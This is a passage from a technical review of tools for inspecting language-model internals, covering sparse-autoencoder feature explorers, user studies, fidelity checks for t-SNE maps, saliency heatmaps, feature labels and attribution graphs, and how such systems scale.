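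In one of the paper's two demonstrations, an expert searched for "plant", accepted a longer wording, chose layer 4 and found an SAE feature labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics". One text in the grid activated the feature strongly but fitted the label badly, because "plant" there meant a factory. The expert concluded that the feature mainly recognises the word "plant", though it also has botanical associations. Raising the feature's strength made the model mention more plants when it continued a sentence about a garden. This demonstration covers all six tasks, and the fourth task exposed the misleading label. The feature would probably fail the factory test suggested above, and a ConceptViz user would have a good chance of noticing.

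### The ConceptViz user study

Li and colleagues also ran a study with 12 undergraduate and master's students in computer science. All had taken part in research on language models and knew something about SAEs, and three had worked on explainability. After 20 minutes of training, they spent 20 minutes on a guided task, identifying the SAE feature most relevant to "negative emotions". For another 20 minutes, they chose their own concept and tried to find and validate at least one meaningful SAE feature. They then filled in a questionnaire and gave an interview.

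On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' average ratings were 4.42 to 4.58 for the system's six views, 4.67 for the workflow, 4.58 for ease of use and 4.33 for ease of learning. The study had no baseline, and the paper gives no success rate or completion time for either task. It also does not specify the correct answer to the guided task. One student said that the system made it quick to find the most relevant layer, and the paper adds that this significantly reduced the time needed, but no measurement supports that.

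The study's guided task needed at most the first four of the six tasks, since a student could name an SAE feature without trying it on new text or steering with it. It hardly tested the first, because "negative emotions" is not an ambiguous phrase like "interest". The open task asked for validation, which gave students a reason to use the last two functions, but the paper does not report an independent check of their conclusions. The questionnaire had an item on each view, and each view serves one task, so the study collected opinions about support for all six tasks but did not measure whether students completed any of them.

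The interviews contain some information about coverage. One student said that steering sometimes took several attempts to reveal anything useful, which an evaluator counting steps would want to record. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guided tasks were meant to demonstrate the main functions and may not reflect real research. The study would have been stronger, and not much harder to run, if half of the students had used Neuronpedia for the same tasks, since it has the same labels and example texts.

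### Choosing which SAE features to inspect

Neuronpedia helps with the later tasks. Users can try an SAE feature on new text, and they can steer a model without their own GPU, according to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*. It is harder for them to decide which of many thousands of pages to open.

Neuronpedia lets users search the site by label or by text. In an example from the documentation, it runs a text search on a sentence about *Great Expectations*. Both searches support locating, because they help users who already have a concept or a text in mind, but they do much less for someone who is exploring.

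Searching by label also has problems. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, built a tool on Neuronpedia's search and found that the query "fox" kept returning SAE features about Fox News. Their tool shows only SAE features whose labels match a prepared list of concepts, such as one with 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories. Users don't have to invent queries, but they can't find features whose concepts are missing from the list or whose labels are bad.

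SAEfarer takes a different approach, which Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, designed for models that sort texts into classes. It ranks SAE features by their connection with the model's predictions and mistakes. Suppose a model sorts news articles by topic, and the user wants to know why it mistakes science articles for business ones. Let $A_f$ be the set of articles that activate SAE feature $f$. The tool ranks $f$ by

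$$r_f = \frac{\text{number of science articles in } A_f \text{ that the model labels as business}}{\text{number of articles in } A_f}$$

The user doesn't need to guess a concept first. An SAE feature that responds to only three articles could top this ranking by chance, so users should also check how often each feature is active, which the tool displays.

Five PhD students each tried SAEfarer for 30 minutes on a news classifier. They generally found the rankings helpful. Some found SAE features with high error rates where the model's confusion looked reasonable, but they could not tell whether the model or the dataset's label was wrong because the tool displayed only a few words around each activation. Most also wanted to see every SAE feature that responds to a given text, which Neuronpedia's search already offers for the models on its site.

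### A table of tasks against systems

A table can show these differences if each cell records whether the user can complete the task, how many steps it takes, and what they must do outside the system. The table below is based on the systems' published descriptions. A step is one entry or choice by the user, and the counts assume that nothing goes wrong. An evaluator should replace them with counts from a trial.

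| Starting point and required result | Neuronpedia | ConceptViz | SAEfarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a concept to an SAE feature with a matching label | Yes, 2 steps: search, open a result | Yes, 3 steps: search, choose a layer, choose a point on the map | No search; the user reads through a ranked table |
| From a sentence to the SAE features most active on it | Yes, 2 steps: choose a set of SAE features, enter the text | Partly: the user first picks an SAE feature, then enters text and selects a token | No; needs code |
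| From a type of classification error to the SAE features linked with it | No; the user must calculate the links elsewhere | No; the user must calculate the links elsewhere | Yes, 2 steps: choose the predicted and the true class |
| From an SAE feature to its response to a new sentence | Yes, 1 step | Yes, 1 step | Yes, 1 step |
| From an SAE feature to its effect on the model's output | Yes, 3 steps: choose it, set a strength, enter a prompt | Yes, 2 steps: enter a prompt, set the strengths | No; needs code |

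Real tasks usually span several rows of the table, so the evaluator has to check whether a system supports every step of a task. Counting the "yes" cells would turn the table back into a feature checklist. Suppose a user wants to find the SAE feature behind a classifier's errors and show that changing it alters the predictions. SAEfarer supports the first step but not the second, and the other two systems don't support the first. The user can take the result from SAEfarer to Neuronpedia only if Neuronpedia has the same model and SAE. None of the three systems supports the whole task, even though each step has a "yes" somewhere in the table.

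Whether work outside the tool is a serious drawback depends on the user. SAEfarer runs inside a Jupyter notebook, a document in which people write and run code, so a programmer could probably display a full article with one more line of code. A domain expert who doesn't program would be stuck there. The table should therefore name the user and record how long the outside work takes that person.

### Which parts of machine learning work the field covers

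An evaluator may also find that no system covers a task at all. *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of where this is likely. It surveys papers from 2016 to 2025 at IEEE VIS, the main visualisation conference. The abstract mentions over 200 papers, but the results describe the 184 that remained after screening 255 candidates.

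They coded each paper in 24 categories. Nine describe the machine learning, including the type of model and its users. Six cover the visualisation, such as what it displays and which stage of the work it serves, and six cover what users can do with it. The last three record what users changed as a result and whether they did so inside the tool. Two people independently coded 41 of the papers and agreed on 94% of the entries. Most of the other papers had one coder, with checks on uncertain cases and on a random sample.

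Of the 184 surveyed systems, 64% support only model development, 20% support only the use of models after deployment, and 16% support both. In the largest group that Xing and colleagues analyse, 95 of 118 workflows display information from the evaluation of a trained model, but only 33 display information from data preparation, 27 from training and 25 from setting up the learning process. (The paper describes these 118 as 80% of the surveyed systems, but they make up 64%. The share is 80% only if systems that support both development and deployment are included.) Someone who wants to find faults in training data before training a model will have fewer systems to choose from than someone who wants to examine errors afterwards.

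The survey also records how often the work led to a change. In 60.3% of the papers, users made a change through the tool, most often to the settings that control training. In 12.5%, they made it elsewhere, for example in code. Another 12% only suggest possible changes, and 15.2% report no action. The last group isn't necessarily a failure, because an explanation alone can complete an auditor's task. But a developer who needs to fix a model should check which group a system falls into.

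A system can offer a function but lack the information people need to complete a task with it. Of 36 systems that let people label data, 22 show neither the correct labels nor the model's predicted labels directly. Xing and colleagues found that many of these instead show how correct and incorrect predictions are distributed. This may help a person decide where to look, but it doesn't show what the model currently predicts for the item they are labelling.

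Xing and colleagues go further and call their survey "unequivocal evidence" of the merits of using visual analytics in machine learning. The counts support this well if it means only that people have used these systems to change models in many different ways, since about 111 papers report a change made through the tool. But the counts can't show that the visual display made the models or the work better, because none of the 24 categories records whether a change improved anything or whether the paper compared the tool with a baseline. A developer who adjusted the training settings and made the model worse would count the same as one who improved it. The counts would also be the same if all the developers would have made the same changes after looking at a simple chart in a notebook.

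The selection of papers makes this worse. They all come from a visualisation conference, where authors have little reason to submit a system that nobody found useful, and the screening removed papers in which people did not interact with the machine learning process. Xing and colleagues also argue that a chart keeps more information than a few summary statistics and takes far less effort to read than the raw data, so it should help developers narrow their search for a good model. This is a plausible reason to expect a benefit, but they did not measure the benefit or the effort in the systems they surveyed. Their list of open problems includes how to evaluate whether a system that only explains a model leads to better results later.

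## Testing whether the display is true to the model

A system can support every step of a task and still lead its user to a false conclusion. A user can complete a step by finding a cluster on a map, a bright patch on a heatmap or a neat label on an SAE feature, and nothing on the screen will look wrong even if it is an artefact. The right test of fidelity depends on how the display can misrepresent the model.

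### Projections that create or hide clusters

Many systems draw a model's internal representations as points on a map. Each point stands for hundreds or thousands of numbers, which a projection method reduces to two. The most popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours and do much less to preserve longer distances.

t-SNE begins by turning the distances between the original points $x_i$ into similarities:

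$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\left(-\|x_i - x_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ sets how far the neighbourhood of point $i$ reaches. The user controls it through the perplexity setting, which is roughly the number of neighbours counted for each point. The algorithm then moves the dots around the plane to bring their similarities as close to the original ones as it can.

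Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance has no effect on this formula, because the factor $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and cancels. Suppose the squared distance between two points is 1 within a group and 9 across groups. Adding 1,000 gives 1,001 and 1,009, so the groups are now barely separate, but t-SNE can draw exactly the same two clusters. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this property to prove that any clustered t-SNE map could also have come from data with almost no separation. They built a barely separated counterpart to a real dataset of 2,638 cells, and the maps of the two datasets are hard to tell apart. The order of each point's neighbours is the same in both datasets, so the map isn't wrong about which points are nearest to each other, but it gives no reliable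 information about how much nearer they are.

t-SNE can also hide clusters. Bergam and colleagues took data with two clear clusters in a high-dimensional space and added a single point at the centre, which was enough to destroy the clustered picture.

Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, ran t-SNE on 500 points from two overlapping groups. It pushed points from the overlap towards one group or the other, and at a perplexity of 5 it also broke the groups into small false clusters. When they ran it on an image classifier's representations, pictures that could belong to either of two classes also landed in well-separated clusters. Someone searching that map for cases that confuse the model would probably miss them. Liu and colleagues provide a score for how far each point moves when its input changes moderately, which helps to find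 these cases. A second score, for sensitivity to tiny changes, helps users avoid a perplexity that is too low.

The easiest test is to redraw the map with several perplexities and random seeds (a seed fixes the algorithm's random choices). *ibUMAP* (2026) compared several UMAP programs and found that five runs without a fixed seed never produced five identical files. Even with a fixed seed, one program gave differing results on one of 71 datasets. Differences between files may be invisible on the screen, so the evaluator should check whether the user's conclusion changes. Whether it does may depend on the method. For maps of text collections, *A Large-Scale Sensitivity Analysis on Latent Embeddings and Dimensionality Reductions* (2024) found that changing the seed disturbed neighbourhoods least in t-SNE and the overall layout least in UMAP.

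A conclusion that changes with the random seed is unsafe, but a conclusion can also be false even if it holds across seeds. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) gives an example of each problem. On one dataset of circles, the number of visible clusters in UMAP's output varied from run to run. On a three-dimensional Gaussian cloud, which has no clusters, the median of 1,000 runs looked almost the same as a single run, and both showed dense and sparse patches that were only noise. Trying a few seeds would therefore have made an analyst more confident in a false pattern.

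The evaluator needs to check conclusions drawn from the display against the original numbers. If a map seems to show two distant groups of SAE features, the evaluator can check whether they are distant by measuring the distances between them in the full space. It also helps to run the tool with the same settings on random data of the same size and see whether similar groups appear.

How much checking a map needs depends on its use. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier evaluations and concluded that both methods suit finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not comparing distances between clusters, cluster densities or class separation. For those comparisons they recommend older methods such as principal component analysis. Their view on outliers is disputed. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE cannot show one point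 as far away from all the others, and in their experiments distant outliers often ended up inside a cluster. A dot that stands apart may be worth examining, but a map without such dots is poor evidence that the data has no outliers. Jeon and colleagues also found that nearly all the studies they examined left out the projection's settings and seed. An evaluator should check whether a system lets its users see and change them.

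### Heatmaps and attention displays

A heatmap colours the parts of an input according to how much they supposedly influenced the output. The simplest kind shows the gradient $\partial S / \partial x$, which measures how much the model's score $S$ would change if a given pixel in the image $x$ changed slightly. Guided backpropagation discards negative values while calculating the gradient, which gives a cleaner picture.

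In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed testing heatmaps by replacing a model's trained weights with random ones. A random network has learned nothing, so a heatmap that stays the same cannot explain what the trained network learned. They randomised the layers one by one, starting from the output, and compared the heatmaps at each step. They also trained models on shuffled labels, which a model can only memorise, and compared their heatmaps with those of normally trained models.

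Gradient heatmaps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation showed no change under random weights, and its pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a model. Adebayo and colleagues warn against judging by eye. Integrated gradients add up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The outline of a bird was still visible with this method after they had randomised several blocks of layers, although the signs of the values no longer matched the original.

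Later work has weakened the case for ranking methods by this test. Guided backpropagation passed in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues point out that pure noise gets an excellent score, because two noisy images have almost nothing in common. They also argue that an accurate heatmap should often stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the random layers above them can't either, so the lake should be dark in both heatmaps.

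Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation test with one that changes the image instead of the model. They covered regions of the image with blurred patches and measured how closely the drop in the model's output followed the heatmap. Guided backpropagation did much better than the plain gradient on this test, the reverse of their ranking on the randomisation test.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. Binder's results are a reason to treat even "necessary" with care. A heatmap that doesn't change at all when every weight is random gives good reason to reject it, but partial similarity proves little. An evaluator can start with the check that randomises the whole network. The next test is to cover the brightest regions of several images and compare the drop in output with the drop from covering random regions of the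 same size. If the two drops are similar, the heatmap does not show what drives the output.

Attention displays need a different test. BertViz draws weights that the model actually computes, so randomising the model would almost certainly change the picture, and passing would mean very little. The doubt is about whether a heavy line has much effect on the output. For token $i$, a head adds up

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

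where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $v_j$ is a value vector, which carries information from token $j$. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09. A weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 5 contributes 0.5, over five times as much, but BertViz draws it as a much thinner line. Later layers may also ignore or cancel what the head adds.

In Vig's display, one head in GPT-2 appears to help the model link "She" with the nurse. To test this, the evaluator has to intervene on the head. If the display is right, switching off the head should make continuations that treat "She" as the nurse less likely, and switching off other heads in the layer should usually have less effect. A small effect would not prove that the head plays no part, since other heads may do the same job, but the display alone would no longer justify concluding that it does.

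### Labels that omit part of what an SAE feature responds to

Researchers often score a machine-written label by giving it to another language model, which has to pick out the passages that activate the SAE feature from a mixture that includes random ones. An inaccurate label can still score well because random passages seldom contain near misses. Few of them mention factories, for example, so the label "references to plants" in ConceptViz could score well even though the SAE feature also responded to a factory.

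Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the randomisation test to these scores in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. The label scores were often similar for the trained and random models, particularly at larger sizes. The usual scores do not capture a difference in the SAE features themselves. Features from random models tended to respond to only one token or a few, while those from trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

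Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead. They held part of it at or near random values and trained the rest. These SAEs scored 0.87 for labels, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's knowledge, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. In a separate experiment on artificial data with 3,200 known components, three of four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the components while accounting for about 71% of the variance. A good label score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found units that the model uses.

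Intervening is a better test here too. New sentences, as in the plant and factory test, can expose an incomplete label, but only switching off the SAE feature shows whether it matters to the model's behaviour. Besides trying new sentences, the evaluator first writes down how the output should change when the SAE feature is switched off. They then compare the real effect with this prediction and with the effects of switching off a few other SAE features that are about equally active.

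### DECODE: separating bad SAE features from bad labels

When a label fails such a test, the problem may be the label or the SAE feature. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) present a visual system for distinguishing the two cases. They loaded it with the 16,384 SAE features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, each with 20 passages that activate it at varying strengths.

Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite serve as explainers, and each describes every SAE feature. Three metrics then score each description, giving every feature nine scores. The fuzz score measures whether a language model can use the description to recognise correctly marked tokens, and the detection score measures whether it can use the description to recognise activating passages. The embedding score numerically compares the meaning of the description with that of the passages, without a language model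 as judge. DECODE also groups similar phrases from the three descriptions and calculates how far the explainers agree. A group counts fully if all three explainers contributed to it, half if two did, and not at all if only one did.

The user then works through three stages. At the first, they compare pairs of SAE features that point in similar directions and judge whether the two divide a concept sensibly. At the second, they read the passages for a single SAE feature and decide whether the descriptions fit. Those with poor descriptions go to the third stage, where the user decides what went wrong. In each stage the user labels a few dozen cases by hand, and a classifier trained on them labels the rest. Every SAE feature ends up in one of five categories:

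| Category | Where the fault lies | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | SAE | Two SAE features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary |
| Noisy activation | SAE | The activating passages have no coherent pattern |
| Missed syntax | Explanation | The descriptions omit a surface pattern, such as a shared part of a word |
| Missed context | Explanation | The descriptions omit a shared topic, field or tone |
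| Well-explained | None found | The descriptions match the passages |

Each category may need a different repair. A better prompt for the explainers might fix a missed word ending, but a new label can't fix an SAE feature that responds to unrelated things.

Three researchers with one to three years of experience in interpretability tried the system in separate three-hour sessions. After the classifier added to their manual labels, 45–51% of the SAE features counted as well-explained and 43–46% as noisy. The researchers agreed much less about the rarer faults, such as missed syntax, where the total was 70 in one session and 1,187 in another.

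To check the labels, Kim and colleagues built a reference set from the 233 SAE features that at least one expert had put in a final category by hand. One of the paper's authors and a language model labelled these features independently, and the author made the final decision after reading the model's reasons. They measured quality by macro-F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms in each category and weights all five categories equally.

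A rule that used only the automatic scores reached 0.36, and the three experts' sessions reached 0.37 to 0.41, a small gain for about two hours of expert work. But the errors were different. The automatic rule caught 10% of the noisy SAE features and labeled 58% of them well-explained, while the experts' sessions caught 67–87%. The experts' manual labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29.

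Combining all three experts' labels raised the result to 0.62. This is weak evidence about the other 16,000 or so SAE features, because the reference set contains only cases that one of the three had labelled by hand. Pooling replaced the classifier's guesses with manual labels and added a net 158 correct labels, while majority voting added only nine. The reference set also contains many hard cases, which probably makes the classifier look worse than it is. Kim and colleagues conclude that the labels are good enough to identify noise as the main fault, but not to diagnose individual SAE features reliably. That seems about right, though the percentages still depend mostly on a weak classifier.

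Checking whether the explainers agree is useful as a second reading of the same passages. If three models describe an SAE feature in three different ways, a person should look at it. But the models can agree and still be wrong, because they may share biases. Agreement also can't reveal a fault that the passages for one SAE feature don't show. One expert found an SAE feature that responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own SAE feature. The descriptions of both were accurate, and the arbitrary boundary appeared only when the expert compared them. The explainers in this study also didn't test whether an SAE feature affects the output, so their agreement is not evidence either way.

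Showing the agreement too early can also mislead people. One expert read the shared phrase "missing" before the passages, looked for that word, found few matches and rejected the descriptions. The expert later noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision, then reversed two other labels for similar reasons. The two experts who read the passages first did not have this problem. A system should probably hide the explanations until the user has looked at the evidence.

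### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows which SAE features influence which others while a model processes a particular input. Each node is an active SAE feature, and each link estimates how much changing one would change another. Users trace how the model reached an output with these graphs, and may also use them to predict what would happen if they switched off an SAE feature.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) shows why such predictions often fail for the TopK SAE, a common type of sparse autoencoder. A TopK SAE gives every unit a score, keeps the $k$ highest positive scores and sets the rest to zero. Li's main example keeps 16 of 32,768. A unit's margin is how far its score must move before it enters or leaves the selection. The usual graph assumes the selection stays the same after an intervention.

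Suppose an SAE keeps only the two highest-scoring units, and three units score 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0, so it keeps the first two. Switching off an SAE feature in the previous layer lowers the second score to 2.9 and raises the third to 3.1. The SAE now keeps the third unit instead of the second, so the second unit's output drops from 3.1 to zero and the third's rises from zero to 3.1. A user of the graph would expect the second unit's output to fall by only 0.2 and would see nothing about the third.

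Li tested five public pairs of TopK SAEs in neighbouring layers. Switching off one SAE feature changed the next layer's selection in 74–89% of cases. When the selection changed, the units that entered or left it accounted for 73–84% of the total squared change. For the main pair, the graph's predictions had a typical error of 0.739, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. Reapplying the selection rule after the predicted change in scores reduced the error to 0.121.

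But the corrected predictions were less accurate about what the model did. On a task where the model had to choose the verb form that agrees with the subject, their average error in predicting the model's preference was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the usual graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. The units that enter and leave exaggerate the change inside the model, and the part of the activity that the SAE fails to reconstruct cancels the excess. So a graph can describe the SAE accurately and still mislead someone about the model, as can an attention display that describes a head accurately.

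The random seed used in training also affects the graph. When Li trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from different seeds, combinations of one SAE's units could reproduce 85% of another's graph, but only 47% when each graph included only its own selected units. Most of the difference involved units just below the selection cutoff.

An SAE feature missing from a single graph is therefore not necessarily irrelevant, since it may have just missed being selected. The links are best used as suggestions for what to test. The user can switch off an SAE feature, run the model again and measure the output directly. When only the changes in the next layer matter, rerunning that part of the model is also quick. On one GPU, 48 interventions took 2.93 milliseconds, compared with 10.3 milliseconds for the corrected graph.

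These results come from small models with 70 and 160 million parameters, and other types of SAE may behave better. On a pair that keeps every positive score, the usual graph had an error of 0.075. The error on the main pair also fell, from 0.739 to 0.017, when Li reduced an SAE feature by a tenth instead of removing it. An evaluator should find out which selection rule a system's SAEs use, and test its graphs with interventions as strong as the ones its users will make.

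## Measuring how far a system scales

A display that works on a small model may fail on a much larger one. Developers often call their systems "scalable", but the word combines three limits. Memory and waiting time limit how large a model or dataset the system can process. The screen limits how many items a user can see and tell apart. Human attention limits how many of those items someone can inspect. A system can be well within one limit and far past another, so an evaluator should measure each separately.

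### What a claim of scalability means

Richer, Pister and colleagues (2022), in *Scalability in Visualization*, treat scalability as a function:

$$E = f(S; R, A)$$

Here $S$ is the size of the problem, such as the number of SAE features, and $R$ is the available resources, such as processors and memory. $A$ stands for the assumptions, including how much effort counts as acceptable. $E$ is the effort, which can be computing time, clutter on the screen or user errors.

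"More scalable" can mean that effort grows slowly as the problem grows, that a new system handles a larger problem than an old one for the same effort, or that it needs less effort at sizes both can already handle. Showing that a system is faster at today's sizes does not show that it will be faster at larger ones. Suppose tool A takes 0.1 seconds plus 20 microseconds per item to redraw a view, and tool B takes 1 second plus 1 microsecond per item. With 16,384 items, A needs 0.43 seconds and B needs 1.02. With 262,144 items, A needs 5.3 seconds and B needs 1.3. Someone who tested only the smaller size would choose the wrong tool for the larger problem.

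Richer and colleagues examined 127 papers from the IEEE VIS conferences of 1990 to 2020 that mentioned scalability in the title, abstract or keywords. Most relied at least partly on a few examples, and only five were mainly about how people's performance changes with size. The search may have missed studies of perception that use other words, but five is still very few. Richer and colleagues advise authors to state a system's limits and report what does not scale.

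An evaluator can find those limits by raising one quantity at a time and keeping everything else fixed:

| Limit | What to raise | What to keep fixed | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Model size, number of SAE features or length of the input | Hardware, settings and the action timed | Preparation time, memory, time per action |
| Screen | Items visible at once | Screen, task and type of data | Correct answers, "unsure" answers and time |
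| Attention | Candidates the user has to search | Number of right answers among them and time allowed | Success, and the share of candidates opened |

Doubling the quantity at each step until the system fails is usually enough. The evaluator should decide beforehand what counts as failure, then plot response time and task success against size. A result such as "Searches took over two seconds with 64,000 or more SAE features, and fewer than half the users succeeded with 8,000 or more" is far more useful than a tick for "supports large models". Testing one quantity at a time can miss limits that depend on two together, so the last test should use the combination the user has.

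### Computation and waiting time

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library for building and displaying attribution graphs. The library trains cross-layer transcoders, which are similar to SAEs. A transcoder learns to reproduce the computation of the layers that work within a single position, instead of reconstructing the activity at one layer as an SAE does. In a cross-layer transcoder, each unit can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. This means graphs have fewer near-duplicate nodes, but training the transcoder takes a lot of compute.

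Draye and colleagues trained one with 65,536 units for each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100 processors. Compression cut the storage for the model's activity from about 20 terabytes to about 4, a factor of five, although they report a maximum compression factor of 3.6. Compression also introduced a reconstruction error of 12.5%, so an evaluator who uses it should repeat the fidelity tests.

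They also ran a proper scaling test, increasing the number of units and plotting memory and speed for two ways of dividing the work between processors. Dividing the units between processors needed far less memory per processor and ran faster than giving each processor a full copy.

The library passes its graphs to another program, Circuit-Tracer, which prunes the less influential nodes and links. Users can then group the remaining nodes in the library's own interface and intervene on a whole group. The evaluation covers the accuracy of the transcoders and the performance of the software, which supports a claim about training at a billion parameters. It includes no test with users, so it does not show that anyone can read the resulting graphs. It also does not show that the library would work on a model with 70 billion parameters.

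Preparation and interaction need separate timings, because developers often make a display fast by doing the work in advance. Seventeen hours of training may be acceptable for a model that a team will study for a year, but not for one that changes every night. The acceptable delay during use depends on how waiting affects people, and there is some evidence on this.

In *The Effects of Interactive Latency on Exploratory Visual Analysis*, Liu and Heer (2014) asked 16 people experienced in data analysis to explore two large datasets, one of flights and one of location check-ins. Each person explored one dataset at normal speed and the other with an extra 500 milliseconds on every query. An extra second had made the system unusable in pilot tests. The participants talked aloud as they worked, and the researchers counted what they said.

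With the delay, people covered less of the data and made fewer observations, generalisations and hypotheses per minute. They also brushed less, meaning they moved the pointer over one chart to highlight the matching data in the others less often. Brushing normally took 20 milliseconds, and the delay made it take 26 times as long. Zooming already took a second, and the extra delay had no clear effect on how often people tried to zoom. People who had the slow session first also made fewer observations and generalisations in the fast session that followed.

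Users are poor judges of this effect. Six of the 16 noticed no difference in speed, and 15 thought that the delay had not influenced them. An evaluator should therefore log response times instead of asking users whether the system felt fast. The study did not require participants to check their findings, however, so it is unclear whether the delay reduced true discoveries, false ones or both.

Half a second is not a universal limit either. In *The Role of Latency and Task Complexity in Predicting Visual Search Behavior*, Battle, Crouser and colleagues (2019) had online workers search a grid of 400 pictures, some of them slow to load, for a dinosaur among birds. Delay significantly affected how people searched only when hints made the task easier. When the researchers varied the delay continuously, its effect grew gradually, with no threshold. Finding a picture is much simpler than investigating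 a model, so these results don't establish how long an auditor can wait for an attribution graph. But they suggest timing each kind of action separately and setting the strictest limits for those that users repeat every few seconds.

### What a screen can show

A 1920-by-1080 display has about two million pixels. If a map spread 16,384 dots evenly across the display, each dot would have about 127 pixels, a square of roughly 11 by 11. With 262,144 dots, each would have about eight pixels, less than a 3-by-3 square. Real maps have dense clusters and need room for labels, so dots begin to overlap at much lower counts.

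A visualisation can become too complex for people to follow long before the screen runs out of pixels. In *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked 22 people with a background in computer science to find the shortest path between two highlighted nodes in each of 42 networks, drawn as dots joined by lines. The networks had 25 to 175 nodes and two, four or six links per node.

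Participants were wrong or unsure more than half the time at 100 or more nodes with two links per node, at 75 or more with four, and at 50 or more with six. The limit depends on both the number of nodes and the number of links per node, so a test that raises only the number of nodes can mislead.

Response time alone would have been misleading too. In the densest networks, it did not rise with the number of nodes (correlation −0.04), although accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. Yoghourdjian and colleagues think people quickly saw that the task was too hard and gave up. On a plot of time alone, this failure would look like good scaling, so an evaluator has to plot success as well.

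Participants could not highlight a node's neighbours or hide anything, so an interactive system should do better, though how much better is mostly unknown. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (2018), a survey of experiments on network diagrams, found that researchers rarely test the size limit directly and tend to use diagrams they assume are small enough to read.

Attribution graphs are far outside the range that Yoghourdjian and colleagues tested. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that even a short prompt can produce millions of links. After pruning, a graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, or at least ten links per node. Readers are unlikely to be able to follow a path through a static drawing of such a graph. Ameisen and colleagues built an interactive interface for tracing the main paths and copying chosen nodes into a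 smaller graph. This removes much of the clutter on screen, but the user still has to decide which nodes to open.

### How much someone can inspect

Suppose a user spends one minute on each unit, enough to read a few passages and judge the label:

| Units | Example | Time at one minute each | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | The SAE for one layer in ConceptViz or DECODE | 273 hours | 7 weeks |
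| 262,144 | An SAE 16 times as large | 4,370 hours | 2.2 years |
| 1,048,576 | The transcoder that Draye and colleagues trained | 17,476 hours | 8.7 years |

The working times assume a 40-hour week and a 2,000-hour year. Draye and colleagues' transcoder took 17 hours to train, and one person would need about a thousand times as long to read it. Working faster does not help enough, because 16,384 units still take 45 hours at ten seconds each.

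Few people need to read everything. Someone who already knows which concept they want can search for it and open ten pages. The calculation matters most for auditors and others who don't know what they are looking for. In a three-hour session, a user can inspect 180 of 16,384 SAE features, or 1.1%. If five of them reveal a fault and the user picks at random, the chance of seeing at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.011)^5 \approx 5\%.$$

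How well a system scales therefore depends largely on how it selects what to show. Systems work around users' limited attention mainly by filtering, aggregating or automatically annotating the data. DECODE's users, for example, labelled only a sample by hand and left the rest to a classifier. Each of these methods can hide something the user needed.

### What filtering and aggregation hide

Filtering removes items that seem unimportant. Ameisen and colleagues prune a graph by keeping the nodes and links that most influence the model's output. Their default settings reduce the number of nodes about tenfold and the share of behaviour the graph explains by 20%. That loss is acceptable for many purposes, but the fault an auditor is looking for could be in the behaviour that the pruned graph no longer explains.

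A filter can also drop effects that its measure of importance does not count. In one example, a model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where the model attends, and their method holds attention fixed. CLT-Forge's graphs miss such effects too. An evaluator can loosen the filter to see whether the user's conclusion still holds, but no setting will reveal an effect that the method never measured. Finding such an effect requires changing the input or the model and observing the output.

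Aggregation replaces many items with one. Ameisen and colleagues merge three units that respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts, because only the first letter matters for the acronym. In a graph about Michael Jordan, they include in a group a unit that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to his name. Both choices make sense for their prompts, but someone who sees only the group's name could easily draw the wrong conclusion about another prompt.

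A group's total effect can also mislead. If one member raises an answer's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5, the group appears to have no effect. A system should let users open a group to see each member's effect, and an evaluator should check a few groups this way.
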